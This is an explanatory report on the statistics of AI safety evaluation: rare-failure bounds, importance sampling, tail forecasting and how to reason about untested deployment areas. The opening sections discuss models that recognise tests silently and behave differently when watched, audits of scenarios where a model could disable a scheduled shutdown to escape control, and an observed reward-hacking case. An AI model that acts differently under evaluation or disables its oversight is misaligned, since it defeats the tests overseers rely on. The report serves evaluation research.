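Ordinary models have no convenient marker to show that they have recognised a test without saying so, but researchers have built models with one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, notes about the kind of data a program expects, to Python code in tests but not in deployment. If the model adds the hints and its reasoning doesn't mention a test, it has probably recognised the test silently.

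Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares stated test awareness with a suitable baseline. Reflection, an American company, had another AI model search Beam's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, both in safety tests and, as the baseline, on deployment-style prompts based on WildChat. The rates of such remarks were similar except in the jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection expected that exception because Beam sometimes says that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist.

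The baseline is useful because the model sometimes mentions tests in ordinary use too, so a rate above zero need not mean that a test is contrived. But WildChat is a stand-in for Beam's own traffic, and it contains chat, while some of the safety tests involve agents with tools. Also, a model that recognised tests but never mentioned them would have a rate of zero both on tests and in ordinary use. Reflection states that a lack of stated awareness is not evidence that the model is unaware. A rate well above the baseline is therefore a reason to distrust a test, but a matching rate only means that this check found no problem.

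Reflection also audited Beam in 16 scenarios that offered it a chance to escape human control, such as by disabling a scheduled shutdown. It ran 20 audits of each scenario and discarded those in which an AI judge considered the model aware of the test, along with audits that were invalid for other reasons. This removes some suspect results but keeps those in which the model recognised the test without saying so. Suppose that in 100 audits a model states its suspicion in 20, recognises the test silently in 40 and is fooled in 40. If it misbehaves in a quarter of the audits that fool it and never otherwise, there are 10 violations. Discarding the 20 audits in which it states its suspicion raises the measured rate from 10% to 12.5%, but the rate when the model believes the situation is real is 25%.

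Evaluators need to look inside the model to find silent recognition. The researchers who built the model with the type hints shifted its internal activity towards the pattern for deployment, and it then behaved less as it does in tests. Anthropic has run such experiments on Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals to run them too. In effect, the evaluators try to create the missing cases with t = 0. This works only if the intervention changes the model's belief about being tested and nothing else that affects its behaviour, which is hard to confirm when the model's behaviour in deployment is unknown.

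Evaluators can also collect real cases where the stakes are low. Reflection has Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with real customers and suppliers, while a partner company, Andon Labs, caps Beam's spending and requires human approval for bank transfers. Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into environments that it can replay many times and with other models. The vending business provides support for predicting how Beam behaves with small amounts of real money, but not for predicting what it would do if it could disable its own oversight.

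## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in a test?

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 randomly drawn chat prompts without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. For n independent prompts with no failures, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

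Putting the rate of a rare failure below one in a million this way takes three million clean responses. At that rate, a product that gives a billion responses a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, at this scale, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 responses has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

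The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 variations on a theme, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The test is then as informative as about 150 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that repeated attempts at one task are not independent trials, and that a published "0%" need not mean zero failures (four in 1,000 would also round to 0%).

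Even a correct limit applies only to the mix of prompts tested, so 3,000 clean chat prompts put no limit on failures in payments.

### The rarest behaviour an audit can catch

Williams and colleagues did a similar calculation for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, to find how common a new kind would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses to catch it. They assumed the audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

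If a behaviour occurs λ times on average in samples of this size, the probability that it occurs fewer than ten times is very nearly

Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to 9.

When the expected number of cases, λ, is 20, the chance of seeing fewer than ten is 0.5%. Twenty cases in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, the threshold Williams and colleagues report. A behaviour with a rate of 1 per 100,000 would occur seven times on average in a sample of that size, and at least ten times in only 17% of such samples.

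The assumption that the audit misses nothing above ten cases is strong, and the only evidence for it is the calculator hacking case. An audit before release also depends on the simulation's accuracy. Replay put GPT-5.4's calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000, below the threshold, but the real rate was 12 times the threshold. If the behaviour had been new in that model, an audit of the replay could have missed it.

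The threshold applies to each kind of misbehaviour separately, and many rarer kinds can add up. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a million responses would together affect one response in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates this total, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in a test of 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The reasoning is that any of the sessions could have come last, and the last session would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in no other session.

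Developers tend to check results as they arrive and stop testing when the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it, and try it on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. With fully accurate failure labels, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure.

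The number is high partly because the researchers divided failures into 538 kinds. Coarser categories would need fewer sessions, but a category such as "data loss" could hide a new way of losing data. The researchers' method can correct for a test mix that differs from the deployment if the importance weights are known and bounded. It cannot put an upper limit on expected harm, and Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

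### Rare prompts and rare responses

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. If f(x) is the probability that the response to prompt x is a failure, the overall rate in deployment is Σ q(x) f(x). A rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure once in a million attempts. Evaluators would have to try more prompts to find the first kind of failure, and repeat the same prompts more often to find the second.

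Published failure rates per prompt sometimes leave the rate per response unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of bad responses could be from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

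Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They collected the answer each model gave when it always chose the most likely next token, and also sampled 10,000 answers per request. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

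| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and use importance weights to recover the original model's rate. With p for the variant and q for the target model, the estimate from k responses is

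(1/k) Σ [q(aᵢ | x) / p(aᵢ | x)] · h(aᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, in an idealised case, that the target model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the variant gives the same harmful answers 20% of the time. Each harmful answer from the variant then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the variant, about 100 would be harmful, so the estimate of the target's rate would be 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluators sampled 500 responses from the target instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

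Angell and colleagues make the variant by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly removing it while the model writes, which makes the model less likely to refuse. Weights of this kind collapsed on long responses when Landesberg and Narayan compared five assistants. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by having the variant write only the first part of each answer and the target model write the rest, so every later factor in the weight is 1. They can also blend some of the target's probabilities into the variant's, and they choose the settings that work best on a tenth of the requests.

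The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. But this comparison is the weakest check for the rarest failures. When the true rate is one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no failure, and the researchers excluded requests whose samples contained none. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no direct sample could confirm.

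Positivity here too requires that the variant be able to produce every harmful response that the target can. Blending formally guarantees this, because if a share α of each token's probability comes from the target, no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. But with α = 0.1 and 20 tokens, the weight could still be as high as 10²⁰, so the guarantee has little practical value.

Suppose the target model gives openly dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, and a polite answer with the wrong dose equally often. Evaluators sample from a variant with weakened refusals, which gives openly dangerous advice 20% of the time but the wrong dose only once in 10 million answers. A sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no wrong dose, so the reweighted estimate of the target's overall failure rate would be about half the true rate. The sample would not reveal the error, because its roughly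 100 harmful answers would all have small, similar weights. This is a practical violation of positivity, and evaluators could reduce the risk by building several variants that fail in different ways.

Errors by the judge also matter more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look 11 times as high. The method needs access to the model's weights, and so far Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

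They also found that f(x) can change enormously with the wording of a request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

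### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They call f(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure, the elicitation probability. Even if no test prompt has produced a failure, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can indicate how high the maximum will be in the larger set.

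They convert each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln f(x)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a score above s) = a · s + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, the exponent falls from 6 to 4 between 100 and 1,000 prompts, so the factor is two-thirds.

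| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A test with one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would very probably have found nothing.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating thousands of answers but leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.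 The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, because a minority of forecasts missed by far more. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

A deployment's risk depends on all its prompts, not only the worst one. The probability of at least one failure among n prompts is 1 − Π(1 − f(xᵢ)), so 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

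Their method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model and people may find new uses for it. The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment is a million-fold increase.

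Extrapolation can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 would have about two. If the test included none, its ten highest scores would all come from other prompts, and extrapolating from them would not predict the failures in deployment.

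Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. This tests whether the forecast carries over to new wordings, but provides little evidence about new requests.

### Without access to the model's internals

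Outside evaluators can often see only prompts and responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare events happen by working through a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, they send it 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses. They make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the shortest of those 100, until they have 1,000 prompts again. Then they repeat this with a higher cutoff.

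For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. One response in ten passed the cutoff at each stage, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar product of conditional probabilities for specific outputs as rare as one in a billion. It also proposes a way to score estimators that still works when one of them returns exactly zero, which would make an error measured on a logarithmic scale infinite.

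Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive responses, which come in degrees. A transfer to the wrong account has no obvious intermediate stage, so evaluators would first need a measure of how close the assistant came to making one, such as how many checks it skipped.

The prompts also differ greatly from what people write. They come from a small open-weight model's vocabulary and a random number generator, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as rates in deployment. They confirmed the method against direct sampling in four cases, none among the rarest.

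### Failures that depend on a new tool

These methods can forecast a rare failure if the test already contains the conditions that produce it. If ordinary medical questions occasionally get a dangerous answer, evaluators can sample more answers or use a less safe variant of the system. If certain wordings are much riskier than others, evaluators can extrapolate from the riskiest ones in the test, provided that the deployment brings more wordings of the same kind. These methods cannot forecast a failure that needs a trigger unlike anything in the test.

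Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers could use future replays to look for failures as rare as one in 10 million, by deliberately sampling risky conversations and then correcting for the skew. They concede that this would not be enough if a new ability brings risks that old conversations don't elicit. A new tool is the clearest example of such an ability.

If the assistant has no payment tool, testers could ask it 10,000 times to send money, or ask a less safe variant, and they would get only text about payments. The rule of three doesn't help, because with no payment tests the upper limit on the payment failure rate is 100%.

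Evaluators can use all of these methods if they connect a payment tool in an isolated copy of the system. Completing 3,000 independent payment tasks without a failure would put the failure rate on such tasks below 0.1%. Payments make up 10% of the planned deployment, so they would add at most 10 failures per 100,000 requests, as long as the test tasks resemble customers' requests and the copy behaves like the real system.

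## What can an evaluator still conclude where support is missing?

Suppose the company has to announce its plans before anyone has built the payment tool, so the evaluators cannot test payments even on an isolated copy. Their 10,000 results still cover nine-tenths of the planned deployment. The conclusions they can draw about the other tenth depend on what they are willing to assume or give up.

| Option | What the evaluators could report | Price |
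|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | About 0.55% of chat and medical requests fail | Leaves out payments |
| Give bounds | Between 0.5% and 10.5% of all requests fail | The range may be too wide to settle anything |
| Extrapolate | About 0.6% fail, if payments fail as often as medical questions | No test result can confirm the "if" |
| Restrict the deployment | About 0.55% fail, if the payment tool stays off | Users lose the feature |
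| Gather new data | At most about 1.0% fail, after 60 payment tests without a failure | Delay, cost and perhaps harm to users |
| Decline | No figure for the whole deployment | Somebody decides without one |

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call such options "retreats" in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* and find versions of them in fields from chemistry to climate science.

### Bounds

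The overall failure rate is the sum of a part that the test covers and a part that it doesn't:

overall rate = (0.45 × 0.105% + 0.45 × 1%) + 0.10 × f,

where f is the failure rate on payments. The bracket comes to about 0.5%. With no assumption about payments, f could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.5% and 10.5%. Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

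The width of the range is the untested share multiplied by the range of f, here 0.10 × 100 = 10 percentage points. With ten million more chat prompts, an evaluator would know the chat failure rate almost exactly, but the range would still be ten points wide because its width doesn't depend on the number of chat tests. Allowing for sampling error in the medical results widens the range to about 0.2% to 11.1%, and more medical tests would reduce that error.

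*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves that filling a gap in support requires either an assumption linking the supported and unsupported regions or new data from the unsupported region.

Assuming an upper limit on f narrows the range in proportion. If payments fail at most 20% of the time, the ceiling is 2.5%, and if they fail at most 5% of the time, it is about 1.0%. Evaluators can also work backwards from the overall rate the company would accept. If that rate is 2%, payments could fail up to 15% of the time, so the evaluators would only have to defend the claim that f is at most 15%.

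Comparing two models sometimes requires less information than estimating either model's failure rate. The rival assistant from the earlier example has bounds of about 0.65% and 10.65%, nearly the same as the first assistant's. But if both assistants would fail equally often at payments, the first assistant's estimated overall failure rate is about 0.16 percentage points lower whatever f is, though chance could easily explain so small a gap.

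Bounds are least useful for agents that take many steps. If the earlier agent has a 5% chance at each step of going outside what the logs cover, the bounds are 40 percentage points wide after ten steps and 92 after 50. Chen and colleagues state that one unsupported step makes the old and new processes "mutually singular", which would mean they have no runs in common. But their proof shows only that some of the new agent's runs were impossible for the old one. In the ten-step case, the other 60% of runs still have support, and evaluators can use them.

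### Narrowing the claim

Reporting 0.55% for chat and medical requests is sound as long as the figure is labeled as applying to those requests. After trimming, evaluators often lose this label by reporting the result for the remaining records under the original heading.

In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) simulated data in which people at one end of a scale almost always received a treatment and people at the other end almost never did. Without trimming, the confidence intervals were very wide but fluctuated around the true effect. The researchers then applied a common trimming rule, which chooses the cut-off that gives the shortest interval. This made the intervals narrow, but they drifted away from the true effect as the region with poor overlap grew.

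Even a correctly labelled claim is of limited help to someone who must act on the part it omits. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. It can text them an offer of a home test kit or an invitation to walk in. To create a gap in support, the researchers removed the women from the data of a real trial of the two messages. Among the remaining men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in. But 57% of the clinic's patients (a simulated group) were women, and the full trial showed that kits made less difference to women. Applying the men's result to the whole clinic therefore overestimated the benefit of offering kits.

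The clinic could restrict its conclusion to men, but it would still have to send women one message or the other. Zivich and colleagues point out that avoiding the decision is itself a decision. An AI company is often in an easier position, because it can leave a new tool switched off.

### Restricting the deployment

Leaving the payment tool off restores positivity by changing the deployment instead of the test. The 0.55% then applies to everything the product does.

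Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, compared this kind of restriction with other remedies for systems that learn from logs which action to take. They began with what goes wrong if nobody does anything. When the logging system never takes certain actions, plain reweighting has a bias of

−Σ (new system's probability of the action) × (the action's average score),

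summed over the unsupported actions and averaged over situations. In other words, reweighting gives every unsupported action a score of zero, and more logs of the same kind will not change that.

Whether zero is a cautious guess depends on how evaluators score outcomes. If a failure counts as 1, zero is the best possible score, and assuming it gives the running example's most optimistic failure rate, 0.50%. If payments failed 20% of the time, that figure would be 2 percentage points too low. If evaluators counted successes instead, the same formula would treat every payment as a failure and imply a failure rate of 10.5%. Sachdeva and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments, where subtracting 1 from every score made plain reweighting perform much worse, even though it doesn't change which action is best.

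The error can also lead a system to choose the wrong policy, however much data it has. Suppose scores run from −1 to 0, and 60% of a policy's choices are unsupported actions that would each score −1. The policy's true average might be −0.7, but the reweighted estimate would be −0.1.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on an image-recognition data set and a credit-card fraud data set, creating logs with larger and larger gaps:

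- Forbidding every unsupported action did poorly, probably because the best action was often among those forbidden.
- Giving unsupported actions the worst possible score usually did somewhat better.
- Predicting their scores with a regression model did well when the model was good, but much worse when the researchers hid some of the input features from it.
- Capping the share of choices that could go to unsupported actions was at least competitive in most settings, and hiding features had no effect on it because it uses no such model.

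They recommend the cap, which evaluators can enforce by checking how far the mean importance weight falls below 1.

They measured success by average performance, which makes forbidding actions look worse than it would in a safety decision. A company that withholds payments loses a useful feature but avoids an unknown risk. It could also cap payments at, say, 1% of the assistant's work by passing most payment requests to staff. Whatever the value of f, the failure rate would then be between about 0.55% and 1.55%. The cap limits the number of failures but not how much money each one loses.

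### Bounds from smoothness

Between assuming nothing and assuming an exact value, evaluators can assume that similar situations have similar failure rates. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, express this as a limit on how fast the expected outcome can change:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂),

where d is the distance between two situations and L is the smoothness constant. A small L is a strong assumption, and an infinite L brings back the Manski bounds.

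Suppose the evaluators have tested an agent on tasks of up to 100 steps and found a failure rate of 3% at that length. If the rate changes by at most 2 points per 100 steps, it must be between 1% and 5% at 200 steps. In general, each tested situation j restricts an untested situation i to within L · d(i, j) of its own rate, and the evaluators keep the tightest limits:

max over j of [f(j) − L · d(i, j)] ≤ f(i) ≤ min over j of [f(j) + L · d(i, j)].

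They cut these limits off at 0 and 1, then average them over the unsupported part of the deployment. In practice, they must estimate f(j). Khan and colleagues prove that untested situations never tighten each other's limits, which makes the calculation quick. They also prove that, with enough data, the result approaches the narrowest bounds the assumption allows.

They tried the method on records from Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose a featured article for each visitor at random. They took an hour of records (16,628 visits) and removed some to imitate a cautious policy that never showed certain articles to people who seemed unlikely to click. They then estimated the click rate under less cautious policies and checked it against the random data. Between 4% and 17% of visits lacked support. Treating a model's predictions for those visits as correct made the estimated click rates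 too high. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. With larger values of L, the smoothness bounds consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the random data.

A second experiment, on a standard yeast classification data set, shows that the method fails when L is too small. With 10,000 records, bounds based on L = 3 contained the true value 97% of the time, allowing a margin of 0.01. With L = 2 they contained it only about 10% of the time, and with L = 1 they never did. In nearly all of those runs, the estimated outcomes changed faster than L allowed, so the method could not produce bounds at all. The values of L that worked restricted the outcomes only weakly. At L = 5, the expected outcome could go from 0 to 1 when a single feature, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.2.

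The method also does not account for sampling error. With 1,000 records, even the Manski bounds contained the true value only 75% of the time, although their assumption held by construction. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the smoothness bounds to future work.

### Defending the smoothness constant

The steepest change among tested situations gives a minimum for L, but no maximum, because behaviour could change much faster outside the tested range. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend finding the largest L at which the decision still holds, rather than fixing L in advance, and then asking whether behaviour could plausibly change faster than that L allows. In the Yahoo data, one policy was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5.

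If the company with the agent would accept a 6% failure rate at 200 steps, the largest tolerable L is 3 points per 100 steps. Suppose the steepest change in the tests was 1 point per 100 steps. For the decision to be wrong, the failure rate would have to start rising three times as fast just beyond the longest test. People can debate whether that would happen using what they know about the agent, such as whether it runs out of memory at 150 steps.

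Ma and colleagues work backwards in the same way and account for sampling error. They use an ordinary confidence interval where overlap is good and a worst-case interval only where it is poor, so the resulting range is shorter than if they used worst-case reasoning throughout. Their method requires them to assume a particular distribution for the noise in the outcomes.

None of this helps much with payments. An agent's 101st step is close to its 100th, but there is no obvious distance between explaining a bank transfer and making one. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes can differ greatly from one category to another. If evaluators set the distance between chat and payments at 1, they can learn something only by choosing an L well below 1. The test provides no evidence to support that choice.

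### The case for and against extrapolation

Extrapolation gives a single figure by assuming that a pattern continues. A second paper by the same group, *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023), uses a simulation to show how well or how badly this can work. The simulated trial of an HIV treatment admitted only people with a CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) of 300 or less, while the population of interest had no such limit. Within the trial, the benefit rose in a straight line with the starting count. In one version of the simulation, the line continued above 300, while in the other the benefit stopped rising at 300 and began to fall at 800.

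| Method | Line continues: average error | Intervals containing the truth | Line bends: average error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the supported group as the whole | −19% | 0% | −10% | 0% |
| Extrapolate the line | +1% | 95% | +22% | 7% |
| Extrapolate, but let the slope change | +2% | 100% | +23% | 95% |

The first column supports extrapolation. When the trend continued, extending it was far more accurate than assuming that everyone resembled the people in the trial. Evaluators who avoid extrapolation often make that cruder assumption without noticing, for example when they use a rate for chat and medical requests as the rate for the whole product.

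The case against extrapolating is that the researchers could not have detected the bend from the trial. The line fitted the supported data perfectly with or without the bend, and the confidence intervals were about equally wide, although with the bend they were nearly always wrong. Zivich and colleagues describe extrapolation as outside knowledge, held with complete certainty, that the pattern does not change at the edge of the data. Anyone who considers their outside knowledge too weak to use therefore has no grounds for extrapolating either. The last row of the table shows a compromise in which the slope can change by up to 0.3 in either direction. This made the intervals more than twice as wide, but they contained the truth at least 95% of the time even with the bend.

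Extrapolation is easiest to defend a short distance beyond the tested range, where the same rules still apply. Evaluators often know where the trend in an AI system's results is likely to change. For example, if a bank asks for a second confirmation above 500 dollars, results for payments of up to 400 dollars are a reasonable guide to payments of 450 but a poor one to payments of 600.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) relies on such short distances. Suppose a company offers a feature only to accounts more than a year old. Accounts just under and just over a year old are probably alike, so comparing them gives an estimate of the feature's effect near the cut-off. If the effect is the same for all accounts, the company can use the estimate to evaluate any other rule. If it isn't, the estimate is still useful for a small change,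 such as moving the cut-off to eleven months. Narita and colleagues used the method to predict that offering coupons to more customers would bring Mercari, an online marketplace, more revenue than the coupons cost. That forecast depends on the extra customers responding like those near the old cut-off.

Tamano looks for support in users' earlier circumstances. A system may never take an action for users in a certain state today, but users who were in similar states last week may have since moved to different ones, and some of them may have received the action. Weights based on last week's state are then finite. The method gives an unbiased result if the prediction model's error depends only on the earlier state and the action. That is a strong assumption when the current state is the reason for the missing data. The method also can't supply data on an action that nobody has ever received,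 such as the assistant's first payment.

### Using outside knowledge

Instead of extrapolating blindly, an evaluator can use experts, simulations and studies of similar systems to set a range of estimates for the unsupported part. Zivich and colleagues used this approach to estimate how much better two HIV drugs were than one for women in the United States. Their trial included 276 women with starting CD4 counts between 124 and 771. About 71% of the 1,932 women in the population sample were in that range, 20% were below it and 9% above it.

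Within the range, two drugs raised the count by 78 more than one drug did. For the other women, the researchers used earlier drug studies to set limits. At worst, two drugs would do slightly harm (−20). At best, they would add 150 for women with low counts and 100 for women with high ones. The bounds follow from the same arithmetic as for payments:

- lowest: 0.71 × 78 + 0.29 × (−20) ≈ 50
- highest: 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94

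Allowing for sampling error, the range based on a modest amount of medical knowledge was 23 to 120, which still favoured two drugs. Extrapolating from a flexible statistical model gave an estimate of 51, with an interval from −47 to 150 that did not rule out harm from two drugs.

Evaluators of the assistant could build a similar range from the steps of a payment. Suppose that the assistant names the wrong recipient 4% of the time in written exercises, and engineers expect a confirmation screen to catch between 50% and 90% of such errors. Payments would fail between 0.4% and 2% of the time, and the failure rate for the whole deployment would be between about 0.54% and 0.70%. This range is far narrower than ten percentage points, but it omits any failure that nobody thought of, such as paying twice after a network error.

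The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the outside knowledge. In the clinic example, using accurate information about women gave almost exactly the same answer as the full trial, while using information with the wrong sign overestimated the benefit of the kits. The accurate information came from the full trial itself, including the deleted women, so this is the best result that outside knowledge could give.

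### Gathering new data

Once the payment tool exists, an evaluator can learn more from a few tests of it than from any number of chat prompts. If the system completed 60 independent, realistic payment tasks without a failure, the rule of three would put f below 5% with about 95% confidence. The ceiling of about 1.0% would then rest on test results rather than on an assumption about f.

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to systems that learn while in use. Its algorithm uses the logs for actions they cover well and collects live results only for the others. But it always picks the action with the highest plausible score, which draws it towards actions with little data. That is sensible for learning which news articles people like but too risky for bank transfers, where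 safety evaluators would want to choose the trials themselves and start on an isolated copy.

A limited release can then provide real requests from real customers, which a copy cannot. Suppose the product handles a million requests a day, and the company switches payments on for 1% of users. That would produce about 1,000 payments a day, and three days without a failure would put f below 0.1%. But if f were 5%, about 50 payments would fail on the first day, so the company would want a low spending limit and a way to reverse transfers.

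If users can volunteer, the careful or technically skilled may sign up first and make fewer ambiguous requests than other users would. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a related problem in comparing language models, where the traits that lead people to choose a model also affect how they rate its answers. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replays of the candidate models on stored prompts, is enough to identify how good each model is. The much larger usage logs only make the estimate more precise. This is a reason for the company to pick the 1% at random.

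A limited release provides support only for the cases it allows. If payments are capped at 50 dollars, the release cannot include a 5,000-dollar transfer, and a release lasting only a few days may not attract the fraudsters who would target a full launch. The company can raise the limit in stages, so that each stage requires only a short extrapolation from the last.

### Declining to give a figure

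When the bounds are too wide to use, nobody can defend an assumption that would narrow them, and new data would be too dangerous to collect, evaluators can decline to estimate the overall rate. This avoids reporting a false figure, but users are still at risk if the company launches anyway. A refusal is more useful if evaluators explain the reason and name the missing evidence, so that the company knows what to do next. For example, they could write, "We cannot give a failure rate for this product because we have no payment tests. If we ran 60 and saw no failures, the upper bound would fall to about 1%."

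## How much support is enough to justify a decision?

Evaluators have enough support when the remaining uncertainty could not change the decision. If the company caps payments at 1% of the assistant's work, the estimated failure rate is at most about 1.55%, even if every payment fails. Allowing for sampling error in the medical results, the rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

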